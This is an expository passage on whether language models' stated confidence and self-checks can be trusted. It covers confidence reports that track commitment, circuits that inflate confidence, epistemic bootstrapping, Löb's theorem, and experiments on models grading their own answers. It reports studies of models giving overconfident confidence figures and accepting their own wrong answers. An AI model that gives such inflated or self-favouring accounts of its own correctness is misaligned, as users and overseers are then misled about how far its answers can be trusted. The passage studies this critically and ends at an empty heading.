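Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, examined this mismatch in eight models. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know." When it gave the rating, it had no information about the later decision. Kumaran then calculated the gap

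$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}},$$

which is positive if the ratings predict what the model will do better than they predict whether it is right. Across 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt, the gap averaged 0.16. For confidence based on output probabilities, it was close to zero.

A positive gap can appear even if the ratings contain only an estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer whose estimate falls below some level, the estimate will predict whether the model answers better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that the output probabilities could explain, in the four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning. The remainder still predicted the decision to answer (median AUROC 0.64) but was no better than chance at predicting correctness (0.49).

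The activations showed a similar pattern. A simple classifier used Gemma-4-31B's activations from just after the answer, before the model had seen the question about withholding it. It predicted the model's later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, whereas one trained to predict correctness reached only 0.66. Kumaran concludes that a confidence report mainly expresses readiness to stand behind an answer.

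A less surprising explanation is that the model often misjudges how likely its answers are to be right, and that its rating and its decision both rely on the same misjudgements. Those shared errors would predict the decision but not whether the answer is right, just as the remainder did. Kumaran accepts that a poor estimate of correctness can still count as confidence. Under either explanation, the rating is a better guide to what the model will do than to whether its answer is right.

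### Why the figures run high

Verbal confidence is also often too high. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the cause in two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They replaced a model's wrong answers with the correct ones and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. In some cases the model's stated confidence fell sharply, even though the answer was now correct. The researchers used these cases to trace the parts of the network that raise stated confidence.

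They found a small circuit, mostly in the middle and late layers. Cutting 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the model's internal preference for high confidence figures over low ones. Mostly the same components appeared across three sets of questions. The circuit responded to the answer in the prompt largely regardless of whether it was correct, so it may make the model sound sure by default.

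Weakening ten of these components improved calibration. The table shows the results for Llama on PopQA, a set of factual questions.

| Change to the components | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Outputs replaced with fixed averages | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Overconfidence pattern partly subtracted | 0.063 | 0.146 |

Replacing the outputs gave almost perfect calibration, but subtracting the pattern gave the better Brier score. A calibration error near zero doesn't show that the model's confidence figures distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that got 20% of questions right and reported 20% confidence every time would have a calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16.

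Some small models barely vary the confidence they state. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a simple percentage. Gemma-3-4B did so for 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, although only 57.2% of them were right. The model had information about which answers were right, but its stated confidence hardly reflected it. That confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance, while a measure based on its output probabilities reached 0.701 and classifiers reading its activations reached between 0.619 and 0.837.

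Cacioli tried to train the model to use this information. For each training question, the target confidence depended on how many of ten sampled answers were right. The planned version of the experiment failed, and AUROC fell to 0.509. Cacioli had kept only questions whose most common answer was correct, so almost every example trained the model to express high confidence.

After Cacioli added the other questions, which wasn't part of the original plan, AUROC rose to 0.774. A control version with shuffled confidence targets stayed at 0.501. But the trained model almost always gave its confidence as 5% or 95%, and it was right 22.3% of the time at 5% and 77.1% of the time at 95%. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well but was not well calibrated. Its accuracy also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. The result needs replication, and larger models may not have the same problem.

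### Confidence in a sentence about confidence

Most confidence reports are about something else, such as a boiling point, but "I am less than 50% confident in this very sentence" is about itself. For a speaker who always knows exactly how confident they are, no level of confidence in that sentence is stable. If their confidence is below 50%, they can tell that the sentence is true, so their confidence should rise to 100%. If it is 50% or more, they can tell that the sentence is false, so their confidence should fall to 0%.

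*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) uses a sentence of this kind to show that the laws of probability conflict with a principle of introspection, which requires speakers to be certain of their own probabilities. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) derives a contradiction from a weaker principle, that anyone who is certain of something is also certain that they are certain of it. Its argument uses the sentence "I am not certain of this sentence" and closely resembles Cook's argument about "I do not believe this sentence."

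These contradictions, like Cook's, arise only for an idealised speaker. Someone who is 30% confident in the first sentence but doesn't realise it has merely failed to notice that the sentence is true.

Philosophers have proposed several solutions for speakers who do know their own confidence. Campbell-Moore extends Kripke's construction to probabilities, so that some sentences get a range of values, which can be as wide as 0 to 1, instead of a single value. Introspection then causes no contradiction if it is stated with the word "true". For example, if it is true that a claim's probability is at least 70%, the speaker is certain that this is true. Campbell-Moore also describes a proposal by Christiano and colleagues that keeps single values but lets speakers know their own probabilities only approximately. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational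 person should suspend judgement about such a sentence.

The same difficulty can arise without an odd sentence. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) adapts an example from Greaves in which Alice is up for promotion. Her insecure boss will promote her only if she is less than 50% confident of getting the promotion, and she can't hide how confident she is. If she knows all this, she has a reason to change whatever level of confidence she settles on.

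### "I will stick with this answer"

Now suppose that Alice's boss likes confidence and will promote her only if she is at least 50% confident that she will get the promotion. Whether she is sure that she will be promoted or sure that she won't be, her attitude is stable, and it turns out to be correct because she has it.

A model's statement "I will stick with this answer" can also help make itself true. The statement stays in the context, so if the user later asks "Are you sure?", the model may keep its answer partly because it has already committed to it. Unlike the truth-teller sentence, "This sentence is true", the statement is made true or false by what the model does next. It can come true even if the answer is wrong.

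Kumaran's results suggest, but don't establish, that "I am 80% sure" may work partly like "I will stick with this answer." Suppose a model labels 100 answers "90% sure", later keeps 90 of them, and is right about 60. The labels are perfectly calibrated as predictions of whether it will keep an answer, with a Brier score of 0.09, but as forecasts of correctness they are 30 points too high and score 0.33. A user who tested the model by asking "Are you sure?" would see it keep nearly all of these answers, and might mistake this for knowledge of the subject.

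The experiment supports only part of this picture. It showed that models tend to keep the answers they rate highly. It did not show that a rating of 90% means a 90% chance of keeping the answer, or that the rating itself influences the decision. Kumaran attributes the link between ratings and decisions to an internal state that influences both. Researchers could test whether ratings also have an effect of their own by showing models altered versions of their earlier ratings before they decide.

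Another experiment could separate readiness to commit from an estimate of correctness. Before the model rates an answer, the researcher would tell it that a mistake would have very serious consequences. Those consequences don't affect whether the answer is right, so an estimate of correctness should stay the same, while readiness to commit should fall.

### Whether models have degrees of belief

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) think it plausible that language models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. They understand a credence as a mental state that, together with what the agent wants, helps explain its behaviour. Researchers can often tell from a model's activations whether a statement it is reading is true. Keeling and Street point out that this doesn't prove the model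 has beliefs, because the activations could carry the same information if the model had desires that happened to be stronger for true statements.

They also doubt that the usual methods would measure credences if models had them:

- Asking the model gives a figure drawn at random from several it might have produced.
- Asking the same question many times and counting the answers gives a result that depends on the sampling settings. Neutral settings can remove this distortion, but there is still no account of why the frequencies should match the model's credences.
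- Output probabilities apply to tokens, not to claims. As Kadavath and colleagues note, "Washington" and "George Washington" are different outputs that can express the same answer, so the probability of either one may understate the model's confidence.

The 2026 experiments allow a partial reply. They found internal states that affect both what models say about their confidence and whether they answer. GPT-4o's decisions also depended on both its confidence and the threshold it was given, much as a person weighs how sure they are against how bad a mistake would be. This is closer to the explanatory role that Keeling and Street require than merely containing information about truth would be.

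But a credence should be separable from what the agent wants, and the commitment results make it doubtful that these internal states are. A state that combines the judgement that an answer is probably right with a readiness to stand behind it is not purely a degree of belief. The experiments also tested only a narrow range of behaviour, whereas a person's belief about a boiling point affects how they plan an experiment as well as whether they answer a quiz question.

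"I am 80% sure" can be read as a forecast even if it is doubtful that the model has credences. Keeling and Street accept that calibrated figures could be useful to engineers whether or not they express credences. They also cite a warning by Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. Users could rely on such a model's forecasts, but its figures wouldn't describe any confidence of its own.

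## Whether a system can certify its own reliability

To find out whether the answers a model gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, someone has to grade them. Suppose the model answers 1,000 questions, judges each of its own answers correct, and concludes that it is never wrong. This conclusion is plainly unjustified, but philosophers disagree about which step is at fault. Much of their debate uses the example of a driver and a fuel gauge.

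### The driver who only reads the gauge

Jonathan Vogel introduced the example in 2000. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge. She has no evidence about whether it is reliable, but she believes whatever it shows. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets out her reasoning roughly as follows:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So the reading matches the tank on this occasion.
4. After many such occasions, every reading has matched.
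5. So the gauge is reliable.

Vogel was criticizing reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, so she is justified in believing step 1. The gauge is reliable too, although she doesn't know it, so she is justified in believing step 2. Step 3 follows by logic, step 4 adds up the results, and step 5 is ordinary induction from a perfect record. Reliabilism therefore seems to allow what philosophers call bootstrapping, where Roxanne learns that her gauge is reliable just by reading it often enough, without ever checking the fuel level another way.

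Stewart Cohen argued in "Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge" (2002) that the problem affects not just reliabilism but any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. In "Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification" (2010), he describes someone who tests their own colour vision by looking at coloured cards. The first card looks red, so they conclude that it is red and that their vision worked. After enough cards they conclude that their colour vision is reliable, though they never asked anyone else what colour the cards were.

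Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, had already described the general pattern. The simplest way to show that sense perception is reliable is to take a large sample of perceptual beliefs and count how many are true. But to check a belief, such as that there was a goldfinch outside the window, someone has to look, examine a photograph, or read an instrument. Anyone who accepts the argument's premises is therefore already relying on perception in practice, even though the premises don't include the conclusion, as they would in an ordinary circular argument. Alston calls this epistemic circularity.

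### The model that marks its own answers

The model's reasoning has the same steps:

1. The model answers that a compound boils at 80 °C.
2. When asked to check, it judges that the compound does boil at 80 °C.
3. So the first answer is correct.
4. The same goes for the other 999, so all 1,000 answers are correct.
5. So the model is never wrong.

Step 5 is too strong a conclusion even if step 4 is true. If the questions were a random sample, 1,000 right answers would show, with 95% confidence, only that the model is wrong less than about 0.3% of the time on questions of that kind. That would still be an excellent record, but step 2 has a more serious problem because the model may check its answer using the same stored information that produced it. If training gave it the wrong boiling point, the answer and the check will probably both be wrong.

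In the extreme case, the model would approve all its answers whether or not it was reliable, so its approval wouldn't change the odds that it is reliable. Titelbaum calls an inquiry "no-lose" if the inquirer knows in advance that it can't count against a claim but will justify the claim if the claim is true. He argues that a correct theory of justification shouldn't allow such inquiries. In his example, a king wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if he has any, and to invent convincing ones if he doesn't. The jester's stories are all true, but the king learns nothing from them because he would have heard equally convincing stories if the jester had no conquests.

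Real models reject some of their own answers, so their approval can be informative, depending on how often they accept their own mistakes. A perfect self-assigned score is therefore suspicious. Suppose a model gets 10% of questions wrong and notices half of its mistakes. It should reject about 50 of 1,000 answers, and if the questions are independent, the chance that it rejects none is $0.95^{1000}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-23}$. A model that approves everything probably makes very few mistakes or notices very few, and the score doesn't show which.

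Cohen accepts that a self-test can reveal some faults. If the colours of the cards seemed to change from moment to moment, the viewer would have reason to distrust their eyes. But a person to whom red things always looked green would notice nothing wrong. Similarly, asking a model the same question several times can expose errors that vary, but not an error the model repeats every time.

A model could also skip the 1,000 questions and write "I am reliable." Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, compares Roxanne with Raymond, who visits an island of knights, knaves and fools. The fools answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger whether he is a knight, hears "Yes" and believes it. Barnett argues that Raymond and Roxanne both make the mistake of trusting a source without any prior reason to think it reliable, even though Roxanne's procedure looks more like a test.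 On this view, if a model's reliability is in question, its opinions about boiling points are in question just as its opinion of its own reliability is.

### Where to stop the argument

On Barnett's diagnosis, the argument fails at step 2. If people need justification for thinking a source reliable before they can justifiably trust it, Roxanne isn't justified in believing that her tank is full, and the model's verdicts don't justify believing that its answers are correct.

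The usual objection is that this requirement leads to scepticism. To learn that perception is reliable, people need to know some facts about the world, but can't learn those facts without perception. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* connects this with the ancient problem of the criterion, in which one needs to know which sources are reliable to know which beliefs are true, and vice versa. Consulting another source only postpones the difficulty, because that source needs support too. A weaker requirement would let people gain both kinds of knowledge at once. James Van Cleve objects that Roxanne could then reason exactly as before, except that she would gain all her knowledge at the end.

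Cohen tries to answer the objection by arguing that people have some justification for trusting perception before they test it. Before seeing a card, a person can reason, "Suppose it looks red. Then it is red. So if it looks red, it is red." Looking at the cards adds nothing to this justification, which explains why the test seems like "spinning one's wheels". Cohen admits that the argument seems like a trick, because it gives people a reason to believe something about how their eyes work without any observation.

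The sceptical objection matters much less for AI models than for perception. A chemist can measure a boiling point without consulting a model, so users can refuse to trust the model until its accuracy has been checked independently and still know plenty about the world.

Vogel rejects a later step, the inference from the gauge's perfect record to its reliability. He accepts that Roxanne can learn of the record but holds that nobody may use a rule to establish that the same rule is reliable. Cohen objects that if Roxanne is justified in believing that the gauge has been right every time, she needs some explanation for its success, and coincidence isn't a plausible one. Cohen also objects that Vogel's ban covers any belief that supports the conclusion, so it seems to rule out step 2 as well, which would make Vogel's reply the same as the one Barnett favours.

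The last step doesn't have to be inductive either. Titelbaum imagines that Roxanne already knows her gauge is either always right or always wrong. A single matching reading then proves it is always right. If the ban applies only to induction, it doesn't stop this argument. If it applies to deduction too, Roxanne may be justified in believing the premises but not a conclusion that obviously follows from them.

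Jonathan Weisberg proposed a different ban, under which a chain of reasoning can't support a conclusion that the starting evidence doesn't support by itself. Cohen replies that someone could then know that a card looks red and is red, but not that its apparent colour matches its real one. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that Weisberg's ban is too broad and milder restrictions would be enough. In the model's case, objecting only to the last step is not enough, because the model could still establish that all 1,000 answers are correct just by agreeing with itself.

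Alston himself accepts some circularity. If people can have justified perceptual beliefs without first being justified in thinking that perception is reliable, a good track record can justify them in thinking that it is. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* argues that no one can defend the reliability of memory without using memory, and that if such circularity were always vicious, no one could give a cogent argument even for the reliability of a car. It concludes that bootstrapping is harmless when people do it critically.

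In a later book, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alston points out the main drawback, which is that one could defend crystal-ball gazing in the same way. If it is reliable, its track record can show that it is. The argument therefore doesn't help people who want to know which sources to trust. Nor will it convince anyone who doubts its conclusion, since they will doubt its premises too. Melchior (2024), in *Bootstrapping and Persuasive Argumentation*, traces this failure to a requirement of rationality, that people should believe a conclusion because of an argument only if they believe enough of its premises. But failure to persuade can't be the whole problem, because nobody in Vogel's example doubts the gauge. Roxanne doesn't know whether it is reliable, and rereading it doesn't seem to help her find out.

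Some circularity may be unavoidable for perception and memory, which people can't do without. But that doesn't justify accepting it for a fuel gauge or a language model, which people can check by other means. Someone can agree with Alston about perception and still insist that the model shouldn't grade its own 1,000 answers.

### Circular evidence and ungrounded truth

Each of the model's 1,000 verdicts is semantically grounded. "Answer 412 is correct" is true or false because of a boiling point, no matter who asserts it or why. "All 1,000 answers are correct" is grounded too, though "I am never wrong" may not be if it covers itself. The problem is that the model's evidence for its verdicts comes only from the model. Alston makes the same distinction when he writes that the presupposition in a track-record argument comes from people's epistemic situation, not from the meaning of the premises.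 Beings who could detect trees without their senses could use the same premises without circularity.

Circular evidence does resemble ungrounded truth. Tracing what a truth-teller sentence depends on, or what the model's confidence in its verdicts rests on, leads back to the starting point. This leaves two possibilities open in each case. The truth-teller can consistently be true or false, and a model would be expected to give 1,000 approvals whether it makes no mistakes or never notices the ones it makes.

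But answer 412 was correct or incorrect before anyone checked it, and a measurement can settle which. No measurement can settle whether the truth-teller is true. The evidence about answer 412 is also circular only when the model does the checking, and not when a chemist does it with a thermometer, whereas the truth-teller is ungrounded whoever asserts it. Evidence can also be partly independent, for example when the checker is a second model trained on somewhat different text. Groundedness doesn't come in degrees, because a sentence either has a truth value in Kripke's least fixed point or doesn't.

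The two problems therefore need different remedies. A developer who gets an ungrounded assurance from a model should ask instead for a claim about the answers or the program. If the claim is grounded but the evidence is circular, the developer can keep the claim and find another way to check it.

### Löb's theorem

Logicians have studied a more precise version of the question, about formal systems. A formal system has fixed axioms and rules for proving theorems from them. One example is Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers. Logicians can code sentences and proofs as numbers, so a system that describes numbers can also describe its own proofs. Let $\Box P$ mean that $P$ is provable in the system. To vouch for its own proofs of $P$, the system would have to prove

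$$\Box P \rightarrow P,$$

or "If $P$ is provable, then $P$." In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that the system can prove this only if it can already prove $P$.

The argument uses three facts about provability:

- If the system proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable.
- The system proves that whenever "if A, then B" and A are both provable, so is B.
- The system proves that whenever a sentence is provable, it is also provable that the sentence is provable.

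It also uses a sentence $L$ that amounts to "If $L$ is provable, then $P$." The coding makes it possible to construct such a sentence. Now suppose that the system proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$. The system can then reason as follows:

1. If $L$ is provable, then "If $L$ is provable, then $P$" is provable, because that is what $L$ amounts to.
2. If $L$ is provable, it is also provable that $L$ is provable.
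3. From steps 1 and 2, if $L$ is provable, $P$ is provable.
4. By assumption, if $P$ is provable, then $P$. So if $L$ is provable, then $P$.
5. Step 4 is $L$ itself, so the system has proved $L$.
6. The system therefore also proves that $L$ is provable.
7. From steps 4 and 6, $P$ follows.

Let $P$ be the false sentence "0 = 1". If a system proves "If 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it also proves that 0 = 1, so it is inconsistent. A consistent system of this kind therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true. It can't even prove its own consistency, a result known as Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

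A consistent system can prove "if this sentence is provable, then it is true" only for sentences it can already prove. For example, Peano arithmetic can't prove the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, a true statement about finite sets, so it also can't prove that the theorem is true if provable. A stronger consistent system can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound (proves only truths), but it can't prove its own soundness.

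Roxanne's reasoning makes it too easy for a reliable source to certify itself. A formal system has almost the opposite problem, because if it certified itself in general, it would prove every sentence, including the false ones.

Löb's theorem also answers the logician Leon Henkin's question about whether the sentence $H$, "This sentence is provable," is itself provable. Since $H$ states only that $H$ is provable, the system can prove "If $H$ is provable, then $H$." By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove $H$, which makes $H$ true.

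The truth-teller, "This sentence is true", looks almost the same as $H$ but has no truth value in Kripke's least fixed point, because no fact outside the sentence determines whether it is true. A proof is a finite string of symbols, which either exists or doesn't. $H$ is a claim about numbers, so it would have a truth value at stage 0 of Kripke's construction.

Replacing "provable" with "true" in Löb's argument would let it prove every sentence, because "If $P$ is true, then $P$" seems obvious whatever $P$ is. Logicians call this Curry's paradox. Kripke's construction avoids it because, when $P$ is false, the sentence "If this sentence is true, then $P$" never gets a truth value.

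Löb's theorem doesn't apply directly to a trained language model, because the model's statements aren't the theorems of a fixed set of axioms. The model may contradict itself from one conversation to another, and it doesn't accept everything that follows from what it has said. It can write "Everything I assert is true", and no rule then commits it to asserting that 0 = 1. Smullyan extended the theorem from proof to belief, but only for idealised reasoners, who can't believe "If I believe P, then P is true" unless they already believe P. Like Cook's ideal believer, such a reasoner is much more logical than any person or current model.

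The most useful claims about a model's reliability are statistical. "I get 95% of chemistry questions right" doesn't mean that every answer is true, and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a researcher from confirming the claim with an independent answer key. The theorem does apply to the formal logic that a proof-checking program uses, if that logic can express enough arithmetic. If such a logic is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. But the program can still check a model's proof without relying on the model's opinion of it.

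## Models that check their own answers

A model's approval of its own answers can't prove that the model is reliable, but it may still help in deciding which answers to keep and which to redo. For this, the model only needs to be more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, which anyone with an answer key can measure.

The basic procedure has three steps. A model answers a question, judges whether the answer is correct, and tries again if it decides that it isn't. The main variants differ in how the model reaches its verdict:

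- Answer in view: the model rereads the question together with its answer, and often its reasoning, and looks for mistakes.
- Separate questions: the model lists the facts and calculations that its answer relies on, turns them into questions, and answers each one without seeing the original answer. It then compares the results. The aim is to stop the model from repeating "80 °C" just because "80 °C" is in front of it.
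- Trained verifier: a developer trains a model, which may be the same one that wrote the answers, to tell right answers from wrong ones.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) summarises three early studies, from 2023 and 2024, with discouraging results. In two of them, models without outside feedback struggled to check their own reasoning and often made their answers worse by revising them. In the third, models couldn't locate their mistakes but could fix them when told where they were. The models in those studies are now several generations old, and experiments from 2026 have had more mixed results.

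### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are right and that it accepts 95% of the right ones when it checks them. If it also accepts a share $f$ of its wrong answers, the probability that an accepted answer is right is

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.80}{0.95 \times 0.80 + f \times 0.20}.$$

This comes to about 93% when $f = 0.3$ and about 84% when $f = 0.7$. The user gains 13 percentage points from the check in the first case and only 4 in the second, although the model treats its right answers the same way in both.

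The figures above are invented, but *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) provides real ones. Gemma-3-27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and got 75.5% of them right. When it saw its answers again, it accepted 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. An acceptance raised the probability that an answer was right only from 75.5% to about 82%. A rejection lowered it to about 16%, but the model rejected fewer than one answer in ten. A rejection from such a model is therefore a good reason to doubt an answer, but its approval adds little confidence.

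### Judging one's own mistakes

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested whether models judge their own answers more leniently than other answers. Six small open models each answered five sets of questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or where an abnormality lies. Each model then judged, in a fresh conversation, whether its answers were correct.

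On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Their other scores imply that they accepted about 84% of their right ones, so they were only about 1.2 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one.

For the main test, the researchers collected 20,394 wrong answers from all six models and had every model judge every answer, without telling it which model had written each one. Since all the answers were wrong, every acceptance was a mistake. The researchers adjusted for how readily each judge accepted answers in general and how hard each model's errors were for any judge to spot, since either could lead a model to accept its own errors. They expressed the result as an odds ratio, which is the odds that a judge accepts its own wrong answer divided by the odds that it accepts another model's.

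The last column of the table converts each odds ratio into a percentage, because an odds ratio of 2 doesn't mean that acceptance is twice as likely. The conversion assumes a judge that accepts half of the other models' wrong answers.

| Judge | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Own wrong answers accepted, if it accepts 50% of others' |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 (7.37–9.87) | 90% |
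| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 (4.68–6.19) | 84% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 (3.63–5.25) | 81% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 (2.81–3.58) | 76% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 (2.11–2.67) | 70% |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 (2.06–2.62) | 70% |

In the invented example, either 30% or 70% of wrong answers got through. The odds ratio between these rates is 5.4, almost exactly Gemma-4's figure. If the model that wrote the answers would accept 70% of the wrong ones and another model would accept 30%, using the other model as the judge raises the share of accepted answers that are right from 84% to 93%. This assumes that both models accept 95% of the right answers, which may be too generous to the other model.

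The models also favoured their own right answers. In a test of 1,200 answers, half of them right, Jin and colleagues found that the models' preference for their own answers was 7.1 percentage points stronger when those answers were wrong (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). The gap was 26 points for Gemma-4 but close to zero for MedGemma, which had the highest odds ratio in the main test. MedGemma may favour its own answers whether they are right or wrong.

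The study doesn't establish why this happens. One plausible cause is that whatever made a model misread a scan the first time makes it misread the scan again. When the researchers hid the original answers and had the models redo 1,503 questions they had got wrong, only 125 of the new answers (8.3%) were right. About three-quarters repeated the old error or were compatible with it. The idea behind asking separate questions is to hide the original answer, but that helped little here because the models hadn't merely been swayed by seeing it.

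Extra information helped only when it was about the exact point being judged. In a smaller test, five of the models judged claims such as "the marked region is in the left half of the image". They were correct in 48% of cases without help, 57% when given the relevant coordinate, and 44% when given the other coordinate, which was accurate but irrelevant.

Jin and colleagues built a better check around this idea. After accepting an answer, the model solves the question again without seeing that answer. It then writes a neutral question about the image that would distinguish between the two answers, such as which side a shadow is on. The same model answers this new question in a fresh conversation that contains neither earlier answer. Finally, it decides which of the two answers the observation supports, without knowing which one it gave first.

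With this procedure the models accepted 39.5% of wrong answers and about 62% of right ones. They were therefore about 1.6 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, which made acceptance better evidence of correctness than before, but still weak evidence. The improvement mattered more when the models used their verdicts to revise their answers over five rounds. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with ordinary self-checks but held steady with the new ones, at 41.3%.

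Medical images seem especially hard. In a separate comparison, models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on everyday ones. The acceptance rates are therefore weak evidence about other subjects, and the leading assistants of late 2026 may do much better even on medical images.

### Recognising a mistake after making it

A model can reject an answer it has just given, which may seem odd. In the trivia experiment, the program always took the most probable token instead of drawing one at random, so each answer consisted of the tokens the model rated most probable. If the model judged its answers by the same probabilities, it would have no basis for rejecting any of them.

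Kumaran and colleagues compare a model checking its own answer to a person using memory. A person may fail to recall the capital of Australia, guess "Sydney", and then recognise that this is wrong, because recognising an answer is a different task from retrieving one. Their results support the comparison. Among Gemma's wrong answers, the output probabilities were no better than chance at predicting which ones it would reject (AUROC 0.48), while its stated confidence predicted this fairly well (0.74). The activations at the line break after the answer, which also influence stated confidence, were better predictors still (0.89 to 0.96, depending on the analysis).

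The researchers also tested whether the activations affect the verdict. When they replaced the answer in the model's input with meaningless averages, the model could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring only the original line-break activations recovered about 74% of the lost ability. Removing those activations from an otherwise intact prompt made no difference, because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information.

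So the verdict depends on an internal assessment of the answer and isn't just a habit of approving. But the assessment is often wrong, and the model then accepts the mistake. Gemma was better at rejecting plausible wrong answers the researchers had planted than at rejecting its own. This fits the results on medical images, though the planted answers may have been easier to spot.

Giving Gemma a second try raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. The answers weren't randomly sampled, so a luckier sample can't explain the gain. But when Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right only about a third of the time. Its stated confidence didn't predict which changes would succeed, and its activations did so only slightly (AUROC 0.61). When Gemma withdraws an answer, users therefore have good reason to distrust that answer but not much reason to trust its replacement.

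### Finding the faulty step

A model that detects a wrong answer to a long calculation still has to find the mistake. Samanta and colleagues had eight open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, write their reasoning in separate steps, each containing one observation, calculation or deduction. When an answer was wrong, the model had to name the first faulty step. The program then deleted that step and everything after it, and had the model continue from that point.

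In one version, the program used an answer key to identify wrong solutions, so the models only had to find and repair the fault. They corrected 34% more wrong solutions this way than when the same reasoning appeared as continuous text and they had to quote the faulty passage. Depending on the model, 36% to 90% of the cuts removed the whole faulty part, compared with 17% to 67% for continuous text. New attempts succeeded 2.7 times as often when no error remained in what the model kept. The researchers had no independent record of where the errors were, so they used the majority view of three Claude models. That is good enough to compare the two formats, but the percentages depend on Claude's judgement.

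In another version, the models had no answer key and decided for themselves which solutions to redo. They flagged 75.7% of wrong solutions and left 74.9% of right ones alone. The whole procedure corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong solutions and made 3.9% of the initially right ones wrong.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how good the model already is. If a share $a$ of its solutions are right, accuracy changes by

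$$0.108\,(1-a) - 0.039\,a,$$

which is positive only if $a$ is below about 73%. A model that started at 60% would gain about 2 points, and one that started at 90% would lose more than 2. The calculation assumes that the same rates apply at every level, whereas a stronger model would probably spoil fewer right answers. But it does explain how a check that finds most errors can still do harm, because a good model has few errors to find and many right answers to spoil.

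Over several rounds of checking, the model became steadily worse at recognising the right solutions that remained, which were the ones it kept doubting. Asking the models separate questions without showing them the solution helped a little, raising the share of wrong solutions they flagged from 55% to 59% without more false alarms.

### Training a model to judge

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, compared two ways of training small Qwen models on mathematics problems. One rewarded a model for solving problems. The other rewarded it only for judging correctly whether its own solutions were right, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions in each batch. The table gives average results on six sets of test problems, which the models had to solve rather than judge.

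| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy after training to solve | Accuracy after training to judge | Tokens used after training to solve | Tokens used after training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Models trained to judge solutions, but never rewarded for solving problems, solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and wrote much less. Training to solve was a weaker substitute for training to judge. When the models judged a different model's solutions, training to solve changed their accuracy by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 percentage points, from the smallest model to the largest, while training to judge improved it by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points. The two kinds of training improved the largest model's judging almost equally, so the asymmetry may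 be weaker in bigger models.

The rewards in this study came from an answer key. A verifier trained this way has learned from an outside check, even if nobody consults the key when the model is in use.

Some developers train a model without an answer key by having it answer each question many times and treating its most common answer as correct. If the model usually makes the same mistake, this rewards the mistake. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this the consensus trap in *CoVerRL*. In one of their runs with an existing method of this kind, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80% as the model's answers became more alike.

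Their remedy is to train the same model as a judge at the same time. The judge learns to accept the most common answer to a question and reject the rarest one. If it rejects most of the solutions that lead to the common answer, the program drops that question from training. With this change, the share of correct rewards stayed above 90%, and on one set of problems Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in judging its own answers rose from 54.0% to 86.5%.

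That rise overstates the improvement in judging. After training, the model solved 76.8% of the problems on the first attempt, up from 50.1%, so accepting every answer would have raised judging accuracy from about 50% to 77%. On a much harder set, the trained model got only 14.6% of its answers right and judged 58.8% of them correctly, while rejecting every answer would have been correct about 85% of the time. Separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers would be more informative than a single accuracy figure.

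Pan and colleagues' method seems to let a model improve its judgement using only its own answers. This is possible because many of its errors vary between attempts, so comparing attempts reveals some of them. But the evidence that the method worked came from test problems with known answers. Without those known answers, nobody could have distinguished improvement from growing agreement on wrong answers.

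### Checks that end outside the model

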